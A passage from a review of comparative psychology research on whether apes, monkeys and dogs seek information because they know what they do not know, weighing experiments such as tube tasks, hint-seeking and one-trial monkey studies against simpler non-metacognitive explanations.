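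Carruthers and Williams think that people wrongly explain even their own looking. People would say that they looked because they didn't know where the food was and wanted to know, and it seems natural to explain the monkey's looking in the same way. On Carruthers and Williams's view, humans are not born with a concept of curiosity and have to build one from simpler concepts such as wanting and thinking, so people describe a simple questioning state as a desire for knowledge.

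The account has some independent support. Pigeons and monkeys will accept less food to find out a few seconds early whether food is coming, even though finding out doesn't make food more likely. Infants who have seen a toy appear to hang in the air will later drop it repeatedly. Carruthers and Williams think that few researchers would credit such young infants, or rats and cats, with metacognition, and that it is therefore simpler to suppose that all these creatures have questioning attitudes. Infants are a better example here than rats, because Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, considers the evidence for metacognition in rats comparatively strong.

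A questioning attitude explains more about the tube task than generalized search does. An answer from any source can end it, so an ape can stop looking once it has inferred where the food must be. It is also directed at a particular fact, so an animal moved by the question *where the food is* would search in the right kind of place. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* requires that a search suit the missing information, but such a search would fit Carruthers's account as well as the metacognitive one.

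Checking on seen trials is harder to explain with the questioning attitude. An ape that has just watched a grape go into a tube already has an answer, so it should no longer be curious. Since curiosity alone doesn't explain why the ape still checks, Carruthers has to combine the questioning attitude with the weighing of risks that he and Williams propose for declined tests. The combination is quite natural and amounts to the rule above.

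Carruthers and Williams suggest giving people an information-seeking task while they either judge their confidence in something else or do an equally hard task that doesn't concern their own minds. If looking is metacognitive, judging confidence should interfere with it more than the other task does, but they predict no difference. They report no result from such a test, but cite a related finding by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave people a test modelled on those in which monkeys decline hard trials, along with a test of explicit confidence judgments. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others on the declining test but worse on the confidence test. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the monkeys' test does not measure metacognition, though they admit that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition. Nicholson and colleagues tested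 declining rather than looking, so their finding is only indirect evidence about looking.

### What defenders reply

Call's reply to the anxiety account applies here too. If failing to remember the food's location triggers the question, something in the ape has registered the failure, and this might count as assessing its own information. Carruthers and Williams would answer that having a memory simply involves acting differently than one would without it. A thermostat-like response to a missing answer does seem too little to count as self-knowledge. Call's reply is more persuasive where apes respond to degrees of certainty, because they then need some measure of how good their information is.

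In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Joëlle Proust asks whether Carruthers's curious animal merely detects that an answer is missing or compares its uncertainty with some threshold. She thinks an animal that makes this comparison is monitoring, which brings "basic questioning" very close to what she calls procedural metacognition. On her view, animals have feelings of certainty and uncertainty that arise from features of their own mental processing, such as how long an answer takes to come or how many rival answers come with it. They learn from experience which of these features tend to precede success. Proust therefore accepts learning as an explanation, but for her the important question is whether animals learn from cues in the world, such as a screen, or from cues in their own processing.

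Carruthers objects that this makes metacognition trivial. Many systems in the brain predict and correct themselves, including those that move the limbs, and it would be odd to call them all metacognitive. Proust replies that metacognition belongs to the whole animal and concerns activities such as remembering and seeking information. It also works through conscious feelings, which the animal can follow or ignore. An animal about to leap is in effect judging whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough to jump. This answers the charge of triviality, but it makes the case for ape metacognition depend on apes having conscious feelings. To support that claim, Proust has to rely on similarities between human and animal brains and behaviour.

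Another reply, *Curious to know* (2024), defends the ordinary view that to be curious is to desire knowledge. It holds that the argument against this view from animals' supposed lack of metacognition rests on questionable assumptions about desires and how we ascribe them. If animals can want to know something without a sophisticated concept of knowledge, the curiosity of a bee or a pigeon is no reason to abandon that view.

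Much of this disagreement is about what to call metacognition, as Proust acknowledges. But there is also a factual question of whether animals have a signal about the quality of their information that is separate from the information itself. Proust cites an experiment in which rats judged which smell was stronger in a mixture and then waited for a reward. How long they were willing to wait reflected whether they had judged correctly, even when the mixture was the same, so they could not have been relying only on what they had learned about each mixture. The activity of some neurons in the front of the brain also predicted whether the choice was correct. This is good evidence of an internal signal, but a first-order theorist could reply that the same mixture smells clearer on some trials than on others, and that the rats relied on the smell.

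Two results that Hampton describes are harder to explain in this way. In the first, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than about low-contrast ones, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. If confidence were simply the strength of whatever guided their choice, confidence and accuracy should have changed together. In the second, a competing task harmed monkeys' judgments of uncertainty more than it harmed the judgments they were uncertain about. Both results suggest that the monkeys make a separate estimate of how well they will do. That estimate might still be about the test, such as how easy the picture looks, and neither result comes from a task in which animals could look for hidden food.

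### The critique of tube experiments as evidence of control

In *Evaluating information-seeking approaches to metacognition*, Crystal and Foote (2011) define control as taking corrective action because one knows that one does or doesn't know something. They complain that researchers have examined claims about monitoring in animals much more closely than claims about control. Looking into a tube is corrective, since it turns a guess into a correct choice. But it counts as control in their sense only if the ape looks because it knows that it doesn't know where the food is, and an ape might look simply because it can't see any food. Crystal and Foote had already argued in *Metacognition in animals* that formal models of simple mechanisms reproduce the data from existing methods, and that the usual standards of evidence for metacognition are therefore inadequate.

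Roberts and colleagues respond by citing the shaken-tube result. It is evidence against a simple habit of looking whenever food is out of sight, but it doesn't establish control in Crystal and Foote's sense, because the apes that looked less could tell from the rattle where the food was.

According to Proust, Hampton adds three restrictions to his four requirements for a behavioural test. The animal's response must not come from competition between responses, from cues in its surroundings or from cues in its own behaviour, such as hesitation. The tube task has trouble meeting the first two. Like the screen, a rattle, a two-minute wait, an awkward angle and a grape are cues in the surroundings. Someone who knew these facts, and how well a particular ape could use a rattle, could predict most of Call's results without knowing anything else about what was in the ape's mind on a given trial.

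Stronger evidence would come from trials that look identical to an observer but differ in what the ape remembers. An ape that monitors its memory should look more on trials where it would otherwise choose wrongly. But once an ape has looked, the tube task can't show what it would have chosen without looking.

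## Whether monkeys must be trained to look

If an animal looks selectively only after practice with the tubes, it may simply have learned that looking helps it find the food when it did not see where the food was hidden. An animal that looks selectively on its first and only trial cannot have learned this during the test. Most of the evidence on this point comes from monkeys, because researchers have tested them both after long training and without any.

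In 2004, Hampton and two colleagues gave the tube task to nine captive rhesus monkeys. The monkeys chose among four opaque metal tubes, one of which held food, and saw the food go in on half the trials. Seven looked into the tubes more often when they hadn't seen the food go in, and looking on those trials helped them find it. But according to *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, they looked selectively only after extensive training and early experiences that had encouraged them to look.

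Encouraging a monkey to look doesn't teach it when to look, but repeated trials can. If a monkey hadn't seen which of four tubes the food went into, looking could raise its chance of getting the food from one in four to near certainty, but looking added almost nothing if it had. A monkey that learned from these results would come to look selectively whether or not it could monitor its own memory.

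### One trial for each monkey

In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, Alexandra Rosati of Harvard University and Laurie Santos of Yale University prevented this kind of learning by testing 120 free-ranging monkeys once each. For half the monkeys, the experimenter laid two tubes on the ground in a V. Each tube was open at its far end, and the inner ends met at a gap where a monkey could look into both tubes. The other monkeys saw a single tube lying crosswise, open at both ends but not in the middle.

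The experimenter tapped the tubes to show that they were empty and appeared to put a fake fruit into one of the outer openings. In the seen conditions the screen stood behind the tubes, and in the unseen conditions she moved it in front of them first. She then took the screen away and left, and the monkey could approach. Because a screen was present in every condition, a monkey could use its position, but not its mere presence, as a cue for where to look.

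Unlike the apes in the original tube task, these monkeys usually had to look to find the food, so the measure was where they went first. Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* gives the results.

| | Monkey saw where the food went | View from the middle could reveal the food | Went to the middle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tubes, seen | Yes | Yes | 13 of 30 |
| Two tubes, unseen | No | Yes | 27 of 30 |
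| One tube, seen | Yes | No | Fewer than a third |
| One tube, unseen | No | No | Fewer than a third |

The difference between 27 and 13 is unlikely to be due to chance (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.0001). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?*, monkeys rarely went to the middle of the single tube, even when they hadn't seen where the food went. This is an important control because a monkey with no reason to prefer the left or the right might just walk straight ahead and reach the middle without wanting to look at anything. Such a monkey should have gone to the middle of the single tube too.

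The results also make it unlikely that the monkeys followed a simple rule such as "go to the middle after a screen blocks the view", but they may have learned a much more general rule earlier in life. They had never seen this apparatus, but they had spent their lives looking for food in places they could not see into. They could have learned that when food disappears, it helps to go where several hiding places are visible at once. An animal that applies this rule to an unfamiliar object on the first attempt is behaving quite flexibly. But the rule is about where food can be seen, so an animal can follow it without knowing that it is ignorant.

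According to Scientific American, Rosati argues that the monkeys showed metacognition because they could have checked the hiding places at random but did not. This is good evidence that they understood something about the tubes, but weaker evidence that they understood anything about themselves. A monkey that hadn't seen where the fruit went would also go to the middle if it were only doing a generalized search, because it could see the most from there.

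Scientific American also reports that monkeys in the unseen two-tube condition took a few seconds longer to start searching, which might mean they were thinking about what to do. But an animal that isn't strongly drawn to any one place would probably also start more slowly.

Another limitation of testing each monkey once is that it shows only that monkeys as a group behave differently when they have and haven't seen the food, not that any particular monkey does. Rosati and Santos also excluded monkeys that ran away, that did not approach within a minute or that another monkey pushed aside. These exclusions are reasonable in a field experiment, but they could affect the comparison if monkeys that saw no way to find the food were more likely to leave. In their review of primate metacognition, Subias and colleagues accept that the study shows monkeys looking without training, but do not think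 it is strong evidence of metacognition by itself.

If looking depends on years of foraging, young monkeys should do it less than adults. Huang and Rosati (2025) tested this in *Early Emergence of Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, another one-trial experiment with a large sample of monkeys, from juveniles to adults. The monkeys went to the central viewing point more often when they needed to look from there to find the food, and juveniles did this about as well as adults. But the younger monkeys were slower to notice that looking from the centre could help.

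This makes a long period of learning less likely, but juveniles have already had plenty of practice at finding food. Generalized search also easily explains the difference between conditions, because no food was visible on the apparatus in the hidden condition, while in the other condition a monkey could find the food without the central view.

### Japanese macaques

Researchers have to test each monkey many times to find out whether it looks selectively. Subias and colleagues did this with ten free-ranging Japanese macaques at a monkey centre on Awajishima, where people have fed the group since 1967. They started training about 30 monkeys, but only these ten stayed at the apparatus long enough to finish.

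The monkeys chose one of four tubes by tipping it over. Their training, if anything, discouraged looking inside. Plugs let the experimenter put food into a tube but stopped the monkey from seeing in, so the monkey had to watch where the food went and remember. Each monkey moved on to the test only after it chose correctly on at least 80% of trials in two consecutive blocks of 12, first with the apparatus low and then with it high.

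On unseen trials, the experimenter passed the food between her hands without a screen until the monkey could not tell which hand held it, then put her fingers into all four tubes and left the food in one. On these trials, monkeys were right 82% of the time when they looked and 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, when they did not. On seen trials, they were right 99% of the time without looking.

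The monkeys looked on 82% of unseen trials and 44% of seen ones. Eight of the ten looked significantly more on unseen trials overall. A ninth, Gattsu, did so only when looking was easy and the food was a peanut, the monkeys' favorite food. The tenth, Yubisashi, looked on nearly every trial of both kinds.

Nine of the ten monkeys looked on their first or second unseen trial, but seven of the ten had already encountered a few unseen trials in a preliminary study with two tubes. The other three, Izuna, Manta and Yubisashi, had not taken part in that study. Across all test trials, Izuna looked on 91% of unseen trials and 34% of seen ones, and Manta on 85% and 28%, so the preliminary study was not necessary for selective looking. But each percentage covers 65 to 80 trials, so Izuna and Manta could have learned when to look during the test.

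Paku, the remaining monkey, shows how practice might produce the pattern. He went more than five sessions without looking, so the experimenters gave him extra sessions of 16 unseen trials with the tubes at the easiest height for looking. He started looking after two of these sessions. In the test, he looked on 93% of unseen trials and 19% of seen ones, making him the most selective monkey in the study. His extra practice had rewarded looking only on unseen trials, and his earlier training had rewarded choosing from memory on seen trials. His results don't show whether he discovered that looking was possible and then used it sensibly, or learned a separate response to each kind of trial.

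### Effort and better food in macaques

If a monkey had only learned to look in response to certain hand movements, effort and food quality should affect its looking equally on both kinds of trial. Subias and colleagues therefore varied effort and food. They made looking harder by lowering the apparatus, and used either a peanut or a piece of sweet potato or carrot. Each monkey had about 12 trials, and often more, in each of the eight combinations of trial type, effort and food. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each monkey looked in six of these combinations, leaving out the two with a peanut and an easy look. When looking was easy, the type of food made no significant difference to how often any monkey looked.

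| | Seen, easy, ordinary food | Seen, hard, ordinary food | Seen, hard, peanut | Unseen, easy, ordinary food | Unseen, hard, ordinary food | Unseen, hard, peanut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaara | 57 | 32 | 41 | 85 | 81 | 43 |
| Gattsu | 57 | 34 | 49 | 76 | 36 | 41 |
| Izuna | 62 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Kikuhime | 60 | 20 | 25 | 95 | 82 | 47 |
| Manta | 44 | 12 | 18 | 88 | 82 | 82 |
| Paku | 17 | 14 | 8 | 100 | 88 | 86 |
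| Puriko09 | 48 | 24 | 52 | 88 | 35 | 67 |
| Spot | 52 | 24 | 42 | 95 | 74 | 63 |
| Tim | 63 | 26 | 52 | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| Yubisashi | 100 | 86 | 69 | 100 | 92 | 92 |

With ordinary food, making looking harder reduced how often the monkeys looked, from 56% to 29% of seen trials and from 92% to 73% of unseen trials. The overall fall is not surprising, because the experimenters adjusted the height for each monkey in every session, aiming for looks on 50–75% of trials in the easy condition and 25–50% in the hard one. The important question is whether the monkeys mainly gave up looks they did not need.

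Five monkeys (Gaara, Izuna, Kikuhime, Manta and Tim) showed this pattern, and in three of them (Izuna, Kikuhime and Tim) the drop in looking on seen trials was statistically significant. But Gattsu and Puriko09 looked much less often on unseen trials, when they needed to look. Puriko09's looking fell from 88% to 35% of unseen trials, and it fell less on seen trials. Across the group, effort significantly reduced looking on both kinds of trial, and Subias and colleagues concluded that it affected them equally. The group did not show the clear pattern that Call found in apes.

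The evidence on food quality is weaker. Four monkeys tended to look more for a peanut when looking was hard, and three of them did so only on seen trials, as the passport effect predicts. None of the increases on seen trials was significant, although Tim's came close, rising from 7 of 27 trials to 12 of 23. Two other monkeys, Gaara and Kikuhime, looked significantly less for a peanut on unseen trials, when they needed to look. The researchers made about 40 comparisons between foods in individual monkeys. Three were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

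Subias and colleagues argue that seven of the nine selective monkeys responded to effort or food in a way that simple learned cues cannot explain. They reach seven by counting tendencies that were not statistically significant. They reply that they may have had too few trials to detect real effects, which is possible, but small samples also produce large differences by chance. Only Tim showed both patterns that Call found in apes. The case against response competition is also limited, because most of these monkeys did not clearly look either more or less on seen trials when the food was better.

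The study helps explain why some untrained monkeys might not look. In preliminary observations, the macaques seldom looked when there were only two tubes, so the researchers used four. A guess between two tubes is right half the time, which may be good enough for a monkey that would have to bend down to look. A monkey that doesn't look in a two-tube test may therefore need a stronger incentive rather than more training.

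Subias and colleagues conclude that selective looking in laboratory monkeys does not result from extensive training. The one-trial experiments support this conclusion better than their own experiment does, because their monkeys each completed between 141 and 425 trials.

### What training can teach

Training does not rule out metacognition either, because animals may learn from cues in their own mental processing as well as from cues in the world, as Proust argues. A person who has often been wrong about phone numbers may likewise learn to check whenever a number feels unfamiliar.

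Some of the best evidence that monkeys can use the state of their memory as a cue comes from heavily trained animals. A review by Subias and colleagues describes a monkey that could decline memory tests and kept doing so appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The monkey could not have told from the pictures on the screen that its memory had failed, though it might have told from the pulses if it felt them only on the trials when they disrupted its memory. Monkeys that learned to decline one test have also declined new ones, which they could not have done if they had only learned which pictures to avoid.

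Subias and colleagues report similar work on information-seeking, in which researchers ruled out six explanations other than memory monitoring. They take this as support for the view that rhesus monkeys use the strength of a memory to decide whether to seek information. Such work needs many trials from each monkey, because researchers have to compare its behavior when its memory is strong and when it is weak, which they cannot do with only one trial per monkey.

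## Whether animals seek information or the sight of food

In the tube task, an animal that wants to know where the food is behaves almost exactly like one that just wants to see food, because both look until the food comes into view. Their behavior differs only when an animal finds the food by exclusion, which is rare. Researchers have therefore changed what the animal needs to find out, which may be what a hidden food is, whether a better food is available, or which picture to touch next. In some of these tasks the animal knows where the food is from the start, and in one it can see food the whole time.

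### Naming a hidden food

Chimpanzees cannot learn to speak, partly because of their anatomy. But researchers have taught some apes to use hand signs, tokens or lexigrams (symbols that stand for words), as *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes. A chimpanzee with this training can earn food by naming it.

Beran, Smith and Perdue (2013), in *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen*, tested three language-trained chimpanzees. The experimenters hid food in a container, and a chimpanzee had to identify the food to get it. It could name the food immediately or visit the container first. In both experiments, the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to visit the container first when they could not know what was in it, and more likely to name the food without checking when they had seen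 it go in.

This result is hard to explain as a search for food, because the chimpanzees knew where the food was but not what it was. On both kinds of trial, the food was out of sight by the time they had to name it, so a chimpanzee that simply liked to see food had equal reason to visit the container on both. Response competition doesn't explain the result either, because, as Perdue and colleagues point out, the chimpanzees named the food at a distance from it.

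The result is less of a problem for the other explanations. These chimpanzees had long experience of naming things, so they could have learned that naming a food works better after seeing it. Carruthers's questioning attitude also fits the result well, if the question is *what the food is* rather than *where the food is*. A chimpanzee that cannot come up with a name has no useful answer to give, and it might go to the container for that reason alone.

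### When the food in view is not the best food

Perdue and colleagues studied three chimpanzees, Sherman, Lana and Mercury, who had a piece of pipe for lifting lids. In the last experiment, the researchers went back to hiding food in different places, but sometimes gave the chimpanzees a reason to keep searching after seeing some.

The foods were a grape and a marshmallow, and all three chimpanzees preferred the marshmallow. At the start of each trial, the experimenter showed the chimpanzee either a grape alone or both foods. She hid the food behind a screen, then raised the screen and lifted one lid. The chimpanzee could either point to a container immediately or first take the pipe, search and hand the pipe back. A second experimenter, who offered the pipe, did not know where the food was or what the chimpanzee had seen.

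The important comparison is between two kinds of trial in which the chimpanzee saw a grape under the lid. In one, the experimenter had hidden only a grape, so the chimpanzee had nothing more to find out. In the other, she had also hidden a marshmallow, and the chimpanzee still didn't know where this better food was. An animal that searches only until it sees food should point to the grape in both cases. All three chimpanzees took the pipe more often when there was also a marshmallow to find, but the difference was significant only for Sherman (p = 0.002) and Lana (p = 0.04), not for Mercury (p = 0.22).

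The chimpanzees seldom took the pipe when they had already seen the best food available, and they usually stopped searching once they had found it.

| | Sherman | Lana | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pipe after seeing a grape, the only food hidden | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Took the pipe after seeing the marshmallow, with a grape also hidden | 0% | 8% | 36% |
| Once searching, stopped when it had found the best food | 100% | 100% | 81% |

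These percentages come from only about ten trials of each kind per chimpanzee, and Lana took the pipe on only about half the trials in which she needed it. Still, the chimpanzees did more than point to food when they saw it and search when they didn't.

A slightly more complicated rule would also explain the result, though. A chimpanzee could remember the best food the experimenter had shown it and search until it saw that food. This rule requires it to keep track of two foods, but not of what it knows. A modified response-competition account could also explain the result, because a grape may be less tempting to an animal that expects a marshmallow. The experiment is strong evidence only against the versions of these accounts in which seeing any food is enough to end a search or trigger a response.

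### Inference and effort with the pipe

An earlier experiment in the same study tested whether the chimpanzees would search when they could work out where the food was. On some trials, the experimenter lifted four lids at once to show four empty containers, which left only one place the food could be. Sherman seldom took the pipe on these trials. Lana took it on 12 of 15 and Mercury on 14 of 15, about as often as when they had seen only one empty container. Perdue and colleagues conclude that Lana and Mercury were probably following a rule of getting the pipe whenever they had not seen food, which did not require metacognition.

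But the way these two searched suggests that they had learned something from the empty containers. Mercury lifted only the lid of the remaining container on 9 of his 14 searches. Lana went to that container first on 6 of her 12, which Perdue and colleagues take as a sign that she had learned little. But a chimpanzee choosing among five containers at random would go there first on only two or three of 12 searches, and would do as well as Lana only about 2% of the time. Both chimpanzees may have had some idea where the food was and checked anyway, like Call's apes, which usually looked first into the correct tube.

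Sherman's behaviour is the best evidence in the study against generalized search, because he chose without ever seeing the food. Perdue and colleagues make this argument, and add that response competition can't explain why he responded to a place where he had seen no food. But he might have learned to point to the container whose lid had stayed shut, as he had 15 of these trials, all with the same pattern.

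Perdue and colleagues then made the pipe harder to get by offering it at a neighbouring enclosure. None of the chimpanzees went to get it after seeing where the food was. After seeing an empty container, Sherman and Lana got it on 75% of trials and Mercury on 95%. Perdue and colleagues say that the extra effort made the chimpanzees more selective, and they connect this with the passport effect. But in the previous experiment the three chimpanzees together had taken the pipe only once in 30 trials after seeing the food, so the extra effort could hardly have reduced searching on those trials. Perdue and colleagues also left out the trials with four empty containers, where Lana and Mercury had searched unnecessarily. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Lana and Mercury would have relied on inference if searching had taken more effort.

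### Finding out about tools

Researchers can also separate information from the sight of food by having the animal look for something it can't eat. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* extends the question from a tool's location to its properties. An ape looking for any tool could stop as soon as it saw one, but an ape that needs a tool with a particular property has to find out whether the one it sees has that property. In 2016, the psychologist Nicholas Mulcahy reported that orangutans in a version of the tube task sought information about whether tools would work.

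This kind of evidence weakens the generalized search explanation, in which an animal searches until it sees food. It is weaker evidence against the learned cue explanation, because apes that have used tools to get food may have learned to inspect them first. It is also consistent with the questioning attitude explanation, since an ape could be curious about whether a stick is long enough without thinking about its own ignorance.

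*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* raises a further problem with earlier information-seeking tasks, which gave the animal only one way to search. Whenever it was stuck, the animal could use a familiar exploration routine that would always provide the missing information. If there were several ways to search and only some were useful, the animal would have to choose one that provided the information it lacked.

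### Hints and partly hidden pictures

Computer tasks remove food from the search, because a monkey looks at pictures on a screen and gets food only after a correct response. In *Information seeking by rhesus monkeys*, Beran and Smith (2011) gave eight rhesus macaques and seven capuchins a test in which they had to match a picture that was covered at first. The monkeys learned to uncover the picture before looking for its match, often in their first session. Pigeons had failed the same test, and mostly refused to look at the picture despite several attempts to encourage them.

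The monkeys were clearly not looking for food behind the cover. However, they could see that the picture was covered, and they could respond to that without detecting that anything was missing from their memory.

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2007), rhesus monkeys had to touch a set of pictures in the right order. They could learn the order by trial and error or ask for a hint that marked the next correct picture, but using hints earned them a less attractive food. The monkeys could already see all the pictures when they asked, so nothing on the screen showed that they needed help. They asked for fewer hints as they learned the order.

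A hint provides only information, so these results count against any explanation based on the sight of food. They also show that monkeys will accept a worse reward in return for help. But each monkey could have learned the value of asking from the rewards it received. When a list was new, trying without a hint usually earned nothing, while asking earned something. Once the monkey knew the list, trying without a hint earned the better food. A monkey that repeated whatever had worked best with a given list would gradually stop asking, whether or not it could tell that it knew the order.

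The same study has other evidence against such narrow learning, although it concerns bets instead of hints. The monkeys had learned to bet on whether their answers to perceptual problems were correct. They transferred this skill immediately to a new perceptual task and to a memory task.

A hint or the removal of a cover usually gives the animal everything it needs at once. In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Adaptively Adjust Information Seeking*, Tu, Pani and Hampton (2015) made monkeys decide how much information was enough. The monkeys had to classify pictures as birds, fish, flowers or people. A grey cover hid each picture, and each touch of a button removed part of the cover. The monkeys could classify the picture at any point or keep uncovering it, and they touched the button more times when each touch revealed less.

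This result rules out a routine of touching the button a fixed number of times. For example, a monkey that needs to see 40% of a picture to recognize a bird needs four touches if each removes a tenth of the cover, and eight if each removes a twentieth. To adjust, the monkey must take account of what it has already uncovered. The task was meant to test the loop between monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens describe.

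But the monkey could be monitoring the picture rather than its own knowledge. It might keep uncovering more of the picture until something looks enough like a bird. Proust might call this metacognition, but Carruthers would not.

Even without food in view, animals may enjoy seeing a sign that food is coming. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* examines this in two monkeys. A first cue indicated a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward. The monkeys could then search three shapes by eye for a second cue, which showed whether the reward would come. Searching was optional, and the outcome came after a fixed delay.

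The second cue told a monkey something new only when the chance of reward was 50%. A monkey that wanted information should have searched mainly on those trials, while one that enjoyed signs of reward should also have searched when a reward was certain. The study concludes that both motives guided the monkeys' exploration. This fits the suggestion that apes take some of their unnecessary looks into tubes because they enjoy the sight of food.

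### Asking to see the answer again

In *Assessment of metacognitive monitoring and control in baboons (Papio papio)*, Malassis, Gheusi and Fagot briefly showed three Guinea baboons two targets on a grid and then asked them to touch where the targets had been. The baboons could respond immediately or press a "Repeat" key to see the targets again. Perdue and colleagues count the baboons among the animals that behave differently when they still need information. The option to look again makes memory easier to study than in the tube task, because the animal has already seen the answer and the question is whether it can tell that it has forgotten.

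In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) let monkeys choose to see the answer to a memory test again before responding. They directly compared seven explanations for why a monkey might do so.

| Hypothesis | Why the monkey asks to see the answer again | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cue association | It has learned to ask when it hesitates or fidgets | No |
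| Rote response learning | It has memorized which response works on each kind of trial | No |
| Expectancy violation | Something unexpected has happened in the trial | No |
| Response competition | Its urge to answer is too weak to suppress asking | No |
| Generalized search | It has nothing to act on, so it explores | No |
| Postural mediation | It has lost a body position that was helping it keep track of the answer | No |
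| Memory monitoring | It detects that its memory of the answer is weak | Yes |

This study is stronger evidence for metacognition than most tube experiments because it tests many simpler explanations against the same behaviour. Ruling out two of them, hesitation and posture, is particularly useful because a monkey could use either as an external reminder. An experimenter who recorded only the monkey's choices might mistake this for knowledge of its own memory.

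The six rejected hypotheses do not include first-order uncertainty, which is hard to distinguish from memory monitoring because a weak memory may simply leave the monkey with a weak expectation about which answer is correct. The study is therefore good evidence that the monkeys respond to the state of their memories, but weaker evidence that they represent that state.

The result still matters, because the strength of a memory is a private signal, unlike the screen or the wait in the tube task. Hampton (2019), who also worked on the seven-hypotheses study, says that monkeys' metacognition sometimes depends on public signals and sometimes on private ones.

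### Evidence that contradicts a belief

In most information-seeking tasks, the animal starts without an answer. O’Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great Apes and Human Children Rationally Monitor Their Decisions*, studied what happens when it has an answer and then sees equally good evidence against it. They give the example of someone who believes it is sunny and is about to leave for the beach when the dog comes in soaking wet. The person might look out of the window before going.

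Their first experiment included 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds. Each participant saw two rewards of different sizes through windows in two boxes, and chose one. Before the participant received anything, the boxes turned 90 degrees to show the rewards through other windows. On consistent trials, the same reward still looked bigger. On conflicting trials, lenses in the windows made the other one look bigger. The participant could then make a final choice immediately or peek into the boxes from above first. All the participants had peeked this way in practice trials without windows.

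Overall, participants peeked more on conflicting trials. This effect seemed to come from the apes and five-year-olds, since the three-year-olds peeked slightly more on consistent trials. But the effect of conflict did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.33), so this experiment alone doesn't show that apes did something three-year-olds could not.

The participants could see a reward in each box whether or not the views conflicted, so the simplest form of generalized search predicts no peeking. Learned responses to a blocked view don't explain the result either, because nothing blocked the view on either kind of trial. Response competition explains it better, because conflicting views could create equally strong urges to reach for each box, and neither might be strong enough to prevent peeking.

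O'Madagain and colleagues consider whether participants were thinking only about the newest evidence. If so, they should have been equally likely on both kinds of trial to peek first into the box that this evidence favoured. But on conflicting trials they were much more likely to peek first into the other box, which their earlier belief favoured. So the earlier belief still affected what they did, although the new evidence had made them look more.

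Another possibility is that conflict makes an animal hesitate, and the hesitation automatically triggers a search. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that an automatic search should be random, while their participants looked in exactly the right places. But the practice trials had taught the participants to find rewards by peeking into the boxes, and the researchers had excluded any who didn't peek. A participant that repeated the routine that had most recently worked would also have looked in the right places.

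The second experiment, with 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds, replaced the conflicting view with a conflicting choice by a partner. The participant and its partner both watched the experimenter put a reward in one of two boxes. On conflicting trials, the experimenter secretly hid that reward in a hole in the floor of the box, and an identical reward was already in the other box. The partner could see inside, so it chose the box where the participant did not expect a reward. Children of both ages peeked more when the partner's choice conflicted with their belief, but the apes seemed to ignore the conflict.

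A direct comparison supports this difference between apes and young children. Apes responded more to conflict between two views than to conflict with a partner (p = 0.037), and three-year-olds did the opposite (p < 0.001). The apes did notice their partners. In another test, where they had no information of their own, they followed their partner's choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, while children did so about 90% of the time.

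This last result may explain why the apes ignored disagreement, whether or not they think about their own beliefs. If an ape treats a partner's choice as only slightly better than a guess, that choice should hardly change where it expects the food to be, and it would gain little by peeking. A second view through a window is much better evidence. When it contradicts the first, the ape has good reason to think the bigger reward could be in either box, so peeking becomes worthwhile.

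O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes knew what they believed and were checking their reasons for believing it. The behaviour fits this description, but the apes may have been comparing evidence about the boxes without thinking about their own beliefs.

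## Dogs, capuchins and other animals that look less selectively

A failure to look selectively is harder to interpret than a success. An animal may not look for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, as may be the case with the chimpanzees that never looked into a tube. An animal that looks on every trial may be unable to tell when it needs to, or may find looking so easy that it has no reason to skip it. A failure is good evidence about self-knowledge only if the animal remembers where it saw the food go, has to guess when it saw nothing, and can learn something useful by looking. Most of the best-known failures don't clearly meet all these conditions.

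### Dogs that ignored a window but went to people

The first test of dogs had a negative result. In 2004, Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave ten dogs a choice between two wooden boxes, one of which held food. As Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020) describe it in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a dog chose a box by pressing a lever on one side, but could first look or sniff through a clear window with small holes on the opposite side. According to Roberts and colleagues, the dogs chose the right box about 90% of the time when they had seen where the food was put, but were guessing when they had not. They almost never went to the window.

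Bräuer and her colleagues concluded that dogs might not have access to what they themselves have seen. Belger and Bräuer (2018) later offered a different explanation in *Metacognition in dogs*. The dogs had learned to press the lever for food before the test began, and they may have been unable to hold back this response even when they had no idea which box to choose.

Roberts reported a similar failure in 2010 with Shannon McMahon and Krista Macpherson. They taught six dogs to choose the one box out of four that had a white side by always putting the food under it. Then they rotated the boxes so that the dogs could no longer see the white side from the starting point. None of the dogs walked round to look for it, and their choices fell to about chance. The dogs chose well again when the experimenters led them on a leash to a spot where the white side was visible, but they returned to guessing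 at the usual starting point.

This failure is a little more informative than the first, because the dogs still knew what the white side meant and the experimenters had shown them where to stand. But the dogs may not have connected standing somewhere else with finding the food, and an animal that doesn't see how to get information won't look for it, even if it knows that it needs it.

Dogs did better when the information came from a person. In the next experiment, seven dogs had to go to one of two people before choosing among three boxes. One person then pointed to the box with food, and the other turned her back. The dogs went to the helpful person on 65% of trials. They found the food 73% of the time after going to her and 36% after going to the other person, about what they would get by guessing.

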